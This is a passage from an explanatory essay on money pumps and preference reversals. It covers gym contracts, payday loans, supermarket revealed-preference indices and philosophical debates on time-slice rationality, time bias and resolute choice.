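The total number of reversals rose slightly for both kinds of price. The students got a new market price after every round, but nobody traded against their inconsistencies, so their losses never became obvious.

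### Paying for a gym and staying at home

A business can profit from customers by selling them a plan they will later abandon, even if their preferences are not cyclic. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled.

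At $10 a visit, the monthly contract saves money for someone who goes more than 7 to 8.5 times a month. People in a survey expected to go 9.5 times a month, but actual attendance was 4.17. Members on the full monthly fee paid over $17 a visit, and 80% of monthly members would have spent less paying by the visit. Over a whole membership, the average loss was about $600 out of $1,400.

Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, so at $70 a month they paid about $160 after they had stopped going. Monthly members had paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had bought an annual contract, which ended unless the member renewed it.

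People who know they will be tempted to stay at home might choose a flat fee so that each visit costs nothing extra. That would explain the high price per visit, but not the mistaken forecast or the late cancellations. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence about either self-control or how efficiently people will get things done. They add that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, so we cannot attribute the whole $600 to shifting preferences.

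Introductory subscriptions can profit from the same kind of delay. Suppose Ben gets a free month, after which the subscription costs $8 a month, and the nuisance of cancelling is as bad for him as losing $10. He discounts everything after the present by an extra half (β = ½), but expects his later selves not to. During the free month he plans to cancel when it ends, because waiting another month would cost him $18 instead of $10. When the time comes, cancelling at once costs the full $10, but cancelling next month seems to cost only

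½ × ($10 + $8) = $9.

Ben puts it off until next month, when he faces the same calculation. Unlike a one-time choice between an earlier and a later reward, a subscription charges him another fee and lets him procrastinate again every month.

### Loans with expensive delays

In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010), Heidhues and Kőszegi study loans with cheap basic terms and large penalties for late repayment. Suppose Ben still has β = ½ and does not expect his preferences to change. A lender offers him two ways to repay a loan.

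| | Due next month | Due the month after | Cost to Ben when he signs | Cost to Ben next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay on time | $100 | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Delay | $40 | $110 | $75 | $95 |

When the borrower signs, he gives both months equal weight and plans to repay on time. The next month, he prefers to delay and pays an extra $50.

Competition among lenders does not remove the penalty. If lending costs nothing, a lender who correctly expects Ben to repay $150 can lend him $150 without losing money. Ben expects to repay only $100, so he chooses this loan over an honest one and borrows more than he otherwise would. The lender makes no profit, but Ben still ends up with debts he did not plan. Competitive markets protected the naive consumer in the earlier theorem partly because she knew the prices she would pay, whereas Ben is wrong about the price of his loan.

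In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, naive borrowers suffer large welfare losses, and banning large penalties for small delays can help them. But the model allows people to borrow only at the start, as Citanna and Siconolfi (2022) point out in *Naïve stochastic present bias and credit*. If people can also borrow later, and are sufficiently inclined to save for an uncertain future, naive people may borrow less than sophisticated ones. Citanna and Siconolfi also say that evidence of overborrowing due to naivety is hard to find.

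The evidence from payday loans is mixed. These loans are small, expensive and due on the borrower's next payday. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite research by Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman, who found that most payday borrowers eventually default on a loan, but only after paying a lot to keep it going. Someone who had foreseen the default could have stopped paying earlier, so Skiba and Tobacman inferred that borrowers were partly naive.

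Hunt Allcott and colleagues later asked customers of a large payday lender how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated this, but the other three quarters were right on average. Experience seems to correct borrowers' forecasts, though an accurate forecast does not stop someone from borrowing. Many of these customers were willing to pay extra for an incentive to avoid future loans, as a sophisticated person with shifting preferences would be.

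### Money pumps in shopping records

Economists also use money pumps to measure how inconsistent people's purchases are. In an example from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), a shopper buys two goods, which we can call coffee and tea.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
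| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper could have afforded the other basket with a dollar to spare. A trader who knew this in advance could buy each basket in the week when it cost $4 and sell it to the shopper in the week when it cost $5, for a total profit of $2.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by what the shopper spent. If xᵏ is the basket bought at prices pᵏ, and the purchases form a circle of n baskets, the index is

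Σ pᵏ · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ · xᵏ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. For the coffee and tea, it is $2/$10, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index from two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. At some point, 396 of the households bought food in a way no single ranking could explain. But the index was typically only about 6%, or $12.80 out of an average monthly food bill of $213. No trader took this money, and the researchers call the trader a fictional character.

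Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of this size. Even if the records were perfect, tastes could have changed in the weeks between purchases. The shopper in the example may have wanted tea for a cold in the first week and coffee for guests in the second. Echenique and colleagues checked for seasonal changes in taste and found no sign that violations were worse between peak and off-peak periods. Regular seasonal changes are therefore an unlikely explanation, but irregular changes, such as those caused by a cold or guests, remain possible.

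A shopper with constant preferences could also produce the pattern by being slow to notice price changes. Lanier and colleagues consider people who choose sensibly but respond to outdated prices. Someone still relying on last week's prices would buy more of whatever had just become expensive.

Lanier and colleagues propose a broader measure, the most that a trader could earn by rearranging all of a person's purchases. This amount can be positive even for someone with a consistent ranking. Suppose a person buys ten loaves at $2 each, then only five at $1 each the next week because they are short of money. They would have saved $5 by buying five loaves in the first week and ten in the second, but their preferences need not have changed or formed a cycle.

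### Why repeated pumping is rare

In the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, contributors struggled to find a clear case of a trader repeatedly selling the same goods to the same person. Since so many people give inconsistent answers, someone could presumably profit from the inconsistency, and the contributors proposed several explanations for why clear cases were hard to find.

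One explanation is that people learn. Chu and Chu's participants needed fewer than two rounds, and the student saw the problem during his first. But people learn quickly only when the loss is obvious. Loomes and colleagues' students did not become more consistent over six rounds of an ordinary auction, and gym members kept paying for months after their last visit. Learning can explain why a money pump would soon stop working, but it doesn't explain why traders rarely start one.

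People may also refuse the trades. Loomes and colleagues note that transparent money pumps mostly occur in confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid these by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These rules work whether or not people's preferences are consistent. Participants in the arbitrage experiments couldn't protect themselves this way because they had to make any trade that fitted their answers. The results therefore show how much people could lose, but not how many would have agreed to trade.

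A third explanation is that most of these people never had cyclic preferences. For gambles, this is largely right. Earlier experiments showed that people often refuse the trades that their prices imply they would accept, and random error may explain many of the remaining reversals. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) compared imaginary bets with bets that the experimenters played out without paying anyone according to the results. With imaginary bets, participants chose the P-bet 67% of the time but priced it higher only 40% of the time. With played-out bets, the figures were 60% and 50%. Reversals were almost as common with played-out bets (39% instead of 41%), but the pattern was now compatible with stable preferences and random mistakes, which a trader cannot rely on.

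Reversals between delayed payments may also be rarer when the money is real. Braga reports an experiment by Peter Bohm in which 32 finance students bid for real payments of 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months. Only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one, compared with 62% to 81% in groups making hypothetical decisions. But the sample was small, the students had unusual training, and the experiment did not test for cycles directly.

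The response-time evidence suggests that some people have cyclic preferences, but exploiting them may earn little money. The participant with a confirmed cycle in the study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues chose among lotteries whose average winnings differed by less than seven euro cents. A trader could probably charge only a few cents for each swap, and would first have to find this person and work out the cycle.

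The nearest everyday cases involve preferences that change over time. A contributor to the forum thread describes an acquaintance who would buy a games console, realise he could not pay his rent, sell the console cheaply, and do the same a few months later. Another contributor describes people who take out a payday loan every month to get their wages two weeks early. According to *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020), Americans borrowed $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, or about 17 cents for every dollar borrowed. At that rate, someone who borrowed $300 every month would pay over $600 a year, though saving $300 once would serve the same purpose. The borrower's preferences may shift every month, but someone who was consistently impatient or could never spare the $300 might borrow in the same way.

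Contracts such as gym memberships avoid most of the obstacles that a trader with a money pump would face. The customer signs once, for something they want at the time, and does not have to buy back what they have just sold. They then lose money in small monthly payments that take effort to stop. Among annual gym members, who had to decide after twelve months whether to renew, average attendance was 27% higher in the second year, probably in part because those who rarely went had let their contracts end.

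## Whether being exploitable through changing preferences is irrational

Many gym members would have saved money by paying for each visit, but people can lose money without having irrational preferences. They may have been unlucky, misinformed or under pressure from a salesman. Philosophers who object to preferences like Ben's have a more specific complaint. After paying $21 for two swaps, naive Ben has the $50 he started with, and on both day 0 and day 10 he would rather have made neither swap. The argument against him runs as follows:

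1. The agent's choices foreseeably lead to an outcome that the agent likes less, at every date, than some other outcome.
2. The agent could have reached the better outcome by a different sequence of choices.
3. It is irrational to carry out a sequence of actions if, at every date, one prefers another available sequence.
4. Preferences that lead someone to do something irrational are themselves irrational.
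5. The agent's preferences are therefore irrational.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects the third step. One of his main examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

### The Russian Nobleman

A Russian nobleman of 20 is fervently left-wing, but knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. Today he can sign a binding contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. If he makes both gifts, their effects will cancel out. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from best (1) to worst (4).

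| Gift arranged at 20 | Gift made at 60 | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | None | 1 | 4 |
| None | None | 2 | 2 |
| Left | Right | 3 | 3 |
| None | Right | 4 | 1 |

At 20 he prefers to sign whether or not he will later give to the right, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whether or not he signed. He therefore makes both gifts, although at both ages he would rather make neither.

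Foresight doesn't help him, because the opportunity at 60 will come whatever he does now. Alice, in Ahmed's example, has the same problem if both of her offers are certain to come. On Monday she ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as accepting only the first offer, accepting neither, accepting both, and accepting only the second. On Tuesday, when she counts Thursday's well-being at a fifth of Wednesday's, those outcomes are worth 58, 72, 60 and 74 to her, respectively. Her two rankings match the two columns of the nobleman's table, so discounting can produce the same conflict as a change of political beliefs.

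### Hedden's defence

Hedden thinks philosophers have been too quick to infer irrational preferences from bad results. An inflated opinion of one's own talents can make one happier and more successful, but that does not make an accurate opinion irrational. Philosophers also apply the inference selectively. Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time, at ever shorter intervals. You like apple, but you will go to hell if you eat infinitely many slices. No single slice makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so each one seems worth eating, and you end up in hell. Few people conclude that there was something wrong with your preferences. (Gustafsson argues that someone who looks ahead is not rationally required to accept every offer in an infinite series like this.)

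Hedden's main argument is about what a person can rationally be required to do. Suppose a hiker reaches a swollen creek. She could wade across but seriously doubts that she can, so she looks for another crossing. It would be odd to call her irrational, or to judge her differently from a second hiker who has the same beliefs and desires but could not get across. Hedden concludes that what people rationally ought to do depends on their present beliefs and desires, and that their options at any moment are only the decisions they can make then.

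Two gifts made forty years apart involve separate decisions. The nobleman can decide at 20 to make a certain series of gifts, and we can assess that decision, but Hedden thinks it is a mistake to call the series itself rational or irrational. On his view, we have to look at what the nobleman believed each time he decided.

- If he believed at 20 that he could bind his later self, but signed the contract without settling what to do at 60, his decision at 20 was irrational. He should have decided to give to the left and never to the right.
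- If he did decide that, and wrongly believed he would stick to it, both of his decisions may have been rational. The money was wasted because of a false belief.
- If he believed at 20 that he could not influence his later choice, signing was rational, and so was giving to the right at 60.

Hedden compares the nobleman's two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners decide separately whether to cooperate with each other or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People commonly say that both prisoners can be rational and still end up with the worse result, and nobody blames that result on an irrational "group" of two. Hedden says the same about a person's selves at 20 and 60.

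His defence is part of a more general position called time-slice rationality. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem …*, defines it as the view that all basic requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single time. The usual reason is that rationality concerns what makes sense from a person's own perspective, and what the nobleman thought forty years ago is not part of his perspective now. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, reports a second reason. Suppose a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. If rationality required a person to keep the same preferences over time, we would have to settle whether the copy is the same person before judging whether a change of preference was irrational. Hedden thinks we can judge the rationality of the original and the copy without settling that.

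### Why the defence does not excuse a cycle

By itself, Hedden's argument about decisions would also imply that the professor who pays the dean to get back the original contract does not act irrationally. Gustafsson replies that the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma fails in that case. The dilemma arises only because the two players have different preferences, whereas the professor has the same preferences at every offer. The professor's later selves also know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

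This reply does not refute Hedden's claim that only decisions can be rational or irrational. In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor's only decision is to pay, which seems rational given the cycle. But the reply does mean that we cannot blame the professor's loss on a conflict between selves who want different things, so the cycle itself must explain it. To conclude that the cycle is irrational, we still need Gustafsson's assumption that a rational person does not knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free.

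Hedden also thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, but not because they lose money. He sketches an argument based on Niko Kolodny's work. A reason-based preference for A over B requires more reason to want A than to want B. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, then there is more reason to want A than C. The reasons for the professor's three preferences therefore cannot all hold, and we can tell this from the preferences alone, without considering any trades. Someone who thinks the strength of reasons can depend on which options are being compared would reject this argument.

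The nobleman's case is different because his rankings at 20 and 60 conflict. At 60 he will know whether he signed the contract, but knowing this doesn't help his two selves coordinate, since he would give to the right either way. Gustafsson's reply therefore doesn't refute Hedden's defence for people whose preferences change, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences. The loss that results from a change in preferences is not enough to show that the change is irrational, though some changes may be irrational for other reasons.

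Richard Pettigrew, whose argument Podgorski summarises, disputes the fourth step instead. He thinks exploitation is a sign of irrational preferences only if some other preferences would have served the person better from all of their actual points of view. For the nobleman, the obvious replacement is to stay left-wing for life. He would then give only to the left, which the actual nobleman, at 60, ranks last, below making both gifts. If Ben did not discount at all, he would never pay for the two swaps, but on day 10 he would turn down $50 for $100 three days later, which the actual Ben would consider a mistake. Podgorski adds that if being exploitable over time were enough to make someone irrational, ordinary changes of preference, such as coming to care more about family than career after having a child, would be irrational too.

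### Preferring pain to be past

Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, even if the one behind them was longer. Philosophers call this time bias. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shows that it can lead someone to choose extra pain for nothing, even though nobody can move pain into the past.

A patient enters hospital on Monday and has an equal chance of two courses of surgery. In the early course, she has four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. In the late course, she has three painful hours on Thursday. She doesn't know which she will have, and after any operation she will forget it for several days. She dislikes risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

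The hospital offers her two pills that change how long her pain lasts on Thursday. She knows about both offers from the start.

| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday the early course is worse, because it leaves her five hours of pain ahead instead of three. If she takes only Monday's pill, she faces 4 hours 31 minutes in the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes in the late one. The pill shrinks the gap from two hours to one and raises her average pain by only a minute, so she takes it.

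By Wednesday the early course has become the better outcome, because its four-hour operation is over. Having taken Monday's pill, she has either 31 minutes or 3 hours 31 minutes of pain ahead. Wednesday's pill changes these to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute. She takes it too, because it narrows the gap from three hours to two without changing the average. Together, the two pills add a minute of pain to whichever course she is having.

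Planning to refuse one of the pills would not have helped her. On each day, she prefers to take the pill on offer whether or not she takes the other. For example, if she expects to take Wednesday's pill, on Monday she faces either 5 hours 30 minutes or 2 hours 30 minutes. Monday's pill narrows that gap from three hours to two, again adding one minute on average. Her rankings of the four combinations of pills follow the same pattern as the nobleman's rankings of gifts.

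On Monday the patient would rather have the late course, and on Wednesday she hopes she is having the early one. The courses have fixed dates, so her ranking of the same options has changed, which makes this a preference shift. But her attitude has stayed the same, since on both days she wants as little pain as possible ahead of her. Ben's hyperbolic discounting is similar, because he applies the same function every day and its results change as the rewards come closer.

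Both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. We need her rankings of the dated courses to find out whether she can end up with extra pain for nothing, since the pills affect pain on Thursday. But she has not changed her mind, because the attitude behind those rankings is the same. The nobleman's underlying attitude does change, because at 60 he has different political aims.

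Dougherty sees four possible conclusions. We could accept that a rational person can add to their own pain in this way, or we could reject time bias, dislike of risk, or the combination of the two. We can't choose among these from the example alone, because the patient takes the pills only if she has both attitudes. Dougherty hesitantly rejects time bias, but admits how hard that is to believe. It would mean that a rational person doesn't mind whether a root canal is about to start or has just finished.

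### Sticking to a plan

If no rational requirements applied across time, some plainly silly behaviour would be hard to criticise. Doody imagines someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Each trade may have matched what the person wanted at the time, but the two together look foolish.

Doody offers an explanation without a rule about sequences. Suppose a game-show contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, so she adds a $50 voucher to the beach prize. A moment later she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. A second contestant doesn't know which of two boxes contains the holiday she wants, so she puts her voucher in the likelier one. Before choosing, she learns that the holiday is in the other box, and she takes it without the voucher. Both women could have had their chosen holiday and $50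 more, but only the first seems to have acted irrationally.

According to Doody, the first contestant could have hidden her fickleness by taking the beach holiday, while the second could not have hidden her bad luck. People want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, partly because others avoid unpredictable partners. The first contestant neglected that desire when she chose. This may explain why such behaviour looks foolish, but it makes the behaviour a mistake only for people who care about looking consistent. Many people would still think that someone who didn't care had made a mistake.

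Defenders of resolute choice think a rational person can have reason to follow an earlier plan even after they come to prefer something else. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, examines this idea with an example. At the start of a coffee break, someone most wants to watch one episode of a television series and would rather watch none than two. After one episode they will want a second, and after the second they will wish they had stopped at one. If they foresee this and simply follow their preferences, they will watch nothing, although at every stage they prefer one episode to none.

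Edward McClennen argued that resolution is rational in cases like this because it makes the person better off by their preferences at every stage. By the same test, the nobleman should make no gifts. Without resolution he makes both gifts, which he ranks third at both ages. Making no gifts is the only outcome he ranks higher at both ages, since giving to one side alone is his worst outcome at one age or the other. A resolute nobleman would therefore give nothing at 20 and keep to that plan at 60.

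David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. In his original example, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. The farmer whose crop ripens first needs help now, and can get it only by sincerely promising to help later. He would then be better off breaking his promise, but a farmer who would break it for that reason will not get help in the first place. Gauthier's rule is to keep a promise if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. The same rule supports keeping a resolution to stop after one episode, because without the resolution the viewer would have watched none.

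Thoma objects that the two cases differ. The farmer's preferences stay the same, so we can use them to judge which way of deliberating serves him best. The viewer's preferences change, and after the first episode the way of deliberating that serves them best lets them watch a second. Even if they still want to watch only one tomorrow, the best policy by their present preferences is to make an exception today and be strict from tomorrow. The same exception threatens Ainslie's man who wants to stay up late just once.

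Thoma also doubts that a person's earlier and later selves can cooperate as the farmers do. If they are separate agents, the later self never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half his field, unasked, in the hope of getting help in return. If they are one agent, that agent has changed their mind about what they want, and nobody has to keep a promise to help a neighbour who now wants to work alone. The argument for resolution works only if the selves are close enough for one to be bound by the other's plan, but not so close that the new preference simply replaces the old one. Thoma sees no plausible way to meet both conditions.

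Gustafsson adds that even good reasons for adopting a plan may no longer apply when it is time to carry it out. At 20 the nobleman can compare following the plan with never adopting it. At 60 he can only compare keeping the money with giving it to the political right, and he prefers to give it. If the plan makes him want to keep the money, he no longer has to choose against his preferences, but then he differs from the man in the example, who prefers to give it. If the plan makes the gift impossible, he has bound himself, which the example does not allow.

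These objections judge a person's choices by their current preferences, which Thoma thinks may be the wrong standard. A tempted viewer may still care most about getting their work done and be briefly confused about what they want. Stopping is then rational because it serves what they care about, and they don't need a theory of resolution to justify it. A person can also be confused when they make the plan. A woman who resolved to refuse pain relief in childbirth may see more clearly what matters to her when she asks for it. But this approach does not help the nobleman, because at 60 he has different political goals and is not confused about them.

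### Changes that people welcome and changes they regret

Dougherty thinks time bias is open to a criticism that does not apply to a change of politics. The nobleman never endorses both his earlier and his later views, since at 20 he regards the later ones as a mistake and at 60 he regards the earlier ones as a mistake. The surgery patient endorses both of her preferences, because on each day she thinks it appropriate to want the remaining pain to be as short as possible. Dougherty finds it plausible that people who endorse their preferences at different times should act as a single agent over that time. He concedes that this seems less plausible the more one thinks of a person's successive selves as different people.

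Endorsing a later preference can mean letting it decide what you do now, or only thinking it will be appropriate when you have it. Someone about to become a parent may expect to care less about work and be glad of it. If she is willing to let her later preferences decide, she will turn down a contract that would tie her to long hours, and an opponent can't exploit the difference between her present and future preferences. The surgery patient endorses her later preference only in the weaker sense. She thinks it will be appropriate on Wednesday, but on Monday she still acts on her Monday preference, so the conflict remains and she ends up with the extra minute of pain.

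Discounting is not quite like the patient's case or the nobleman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes people who plan to save for retirement but spend each contribution on some small indulgence when the time comes, against their own plan, and will soon regret it. Similarly, a sophisticated Ben regrets on day 0 that he will take the $50 on day 10, and would pay to prevent it, which makes him resemble the young nobleman. But unlike the nobleman, who gives nothing to the right at 20, Ben already has on day 0 the impatience he objects to in his later self. He would take $50 immediately over $100 in three days.

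Podgorski uses this feature to sketch a new argument against discounters like Ben, which he calls Kantian. It has three premises:

- Anyone who discounts in a non-exponential way, and keeps discounting in the same way from each new date, is exploitable.
- Anyone who discounts in a certain way today is committed to endorsing the same way of discounting later.
- It is irrational to endorse, at one time, a pattern of preferences that would make one exploitable.

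If the premises are true, Ben is already irrational on day 0, whatever he does later. Even Hedden could accept this, because what Ben endorses at a single time is what makes him irrational. The argument would not apply to the nobleman, because at 20 he does not endorse the views he will hold at 60.

The difficulty is saying what "endorsing" means here. It cannot mean believing that the later preference is rational, since Ben might have good evidence for that belief even if it is false. It also cannot mean wanting to have the later preference. On day 0, Ben would like his later self to wait for the $100, so his present preferences give him a reason to hope that he will not keep discounting in the same way. Podgorski recognises the problem and leaves it open.

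The second premise also seems too strong for the version of Ben whose hyperbolic weights stay attached to calendar dates, and who therefore never reverses his preferences. The argument would still imply that he is irrational because of preferences he neither has nor wants.

Ben's view of his own impatience therefore matters. If he considers it reasonable to take $50 today over $100 in three days, he has trouble explaining why it will be a mistake to do so on day 10, and Dougherty's criticism has some force against him. If he sees his impatience as a weakness on both days, he does not endorse the pattern that makes him exploitable. But he then acts against his own judgement when he takes the $50, and we can criticise that choice without any rule about sequences.
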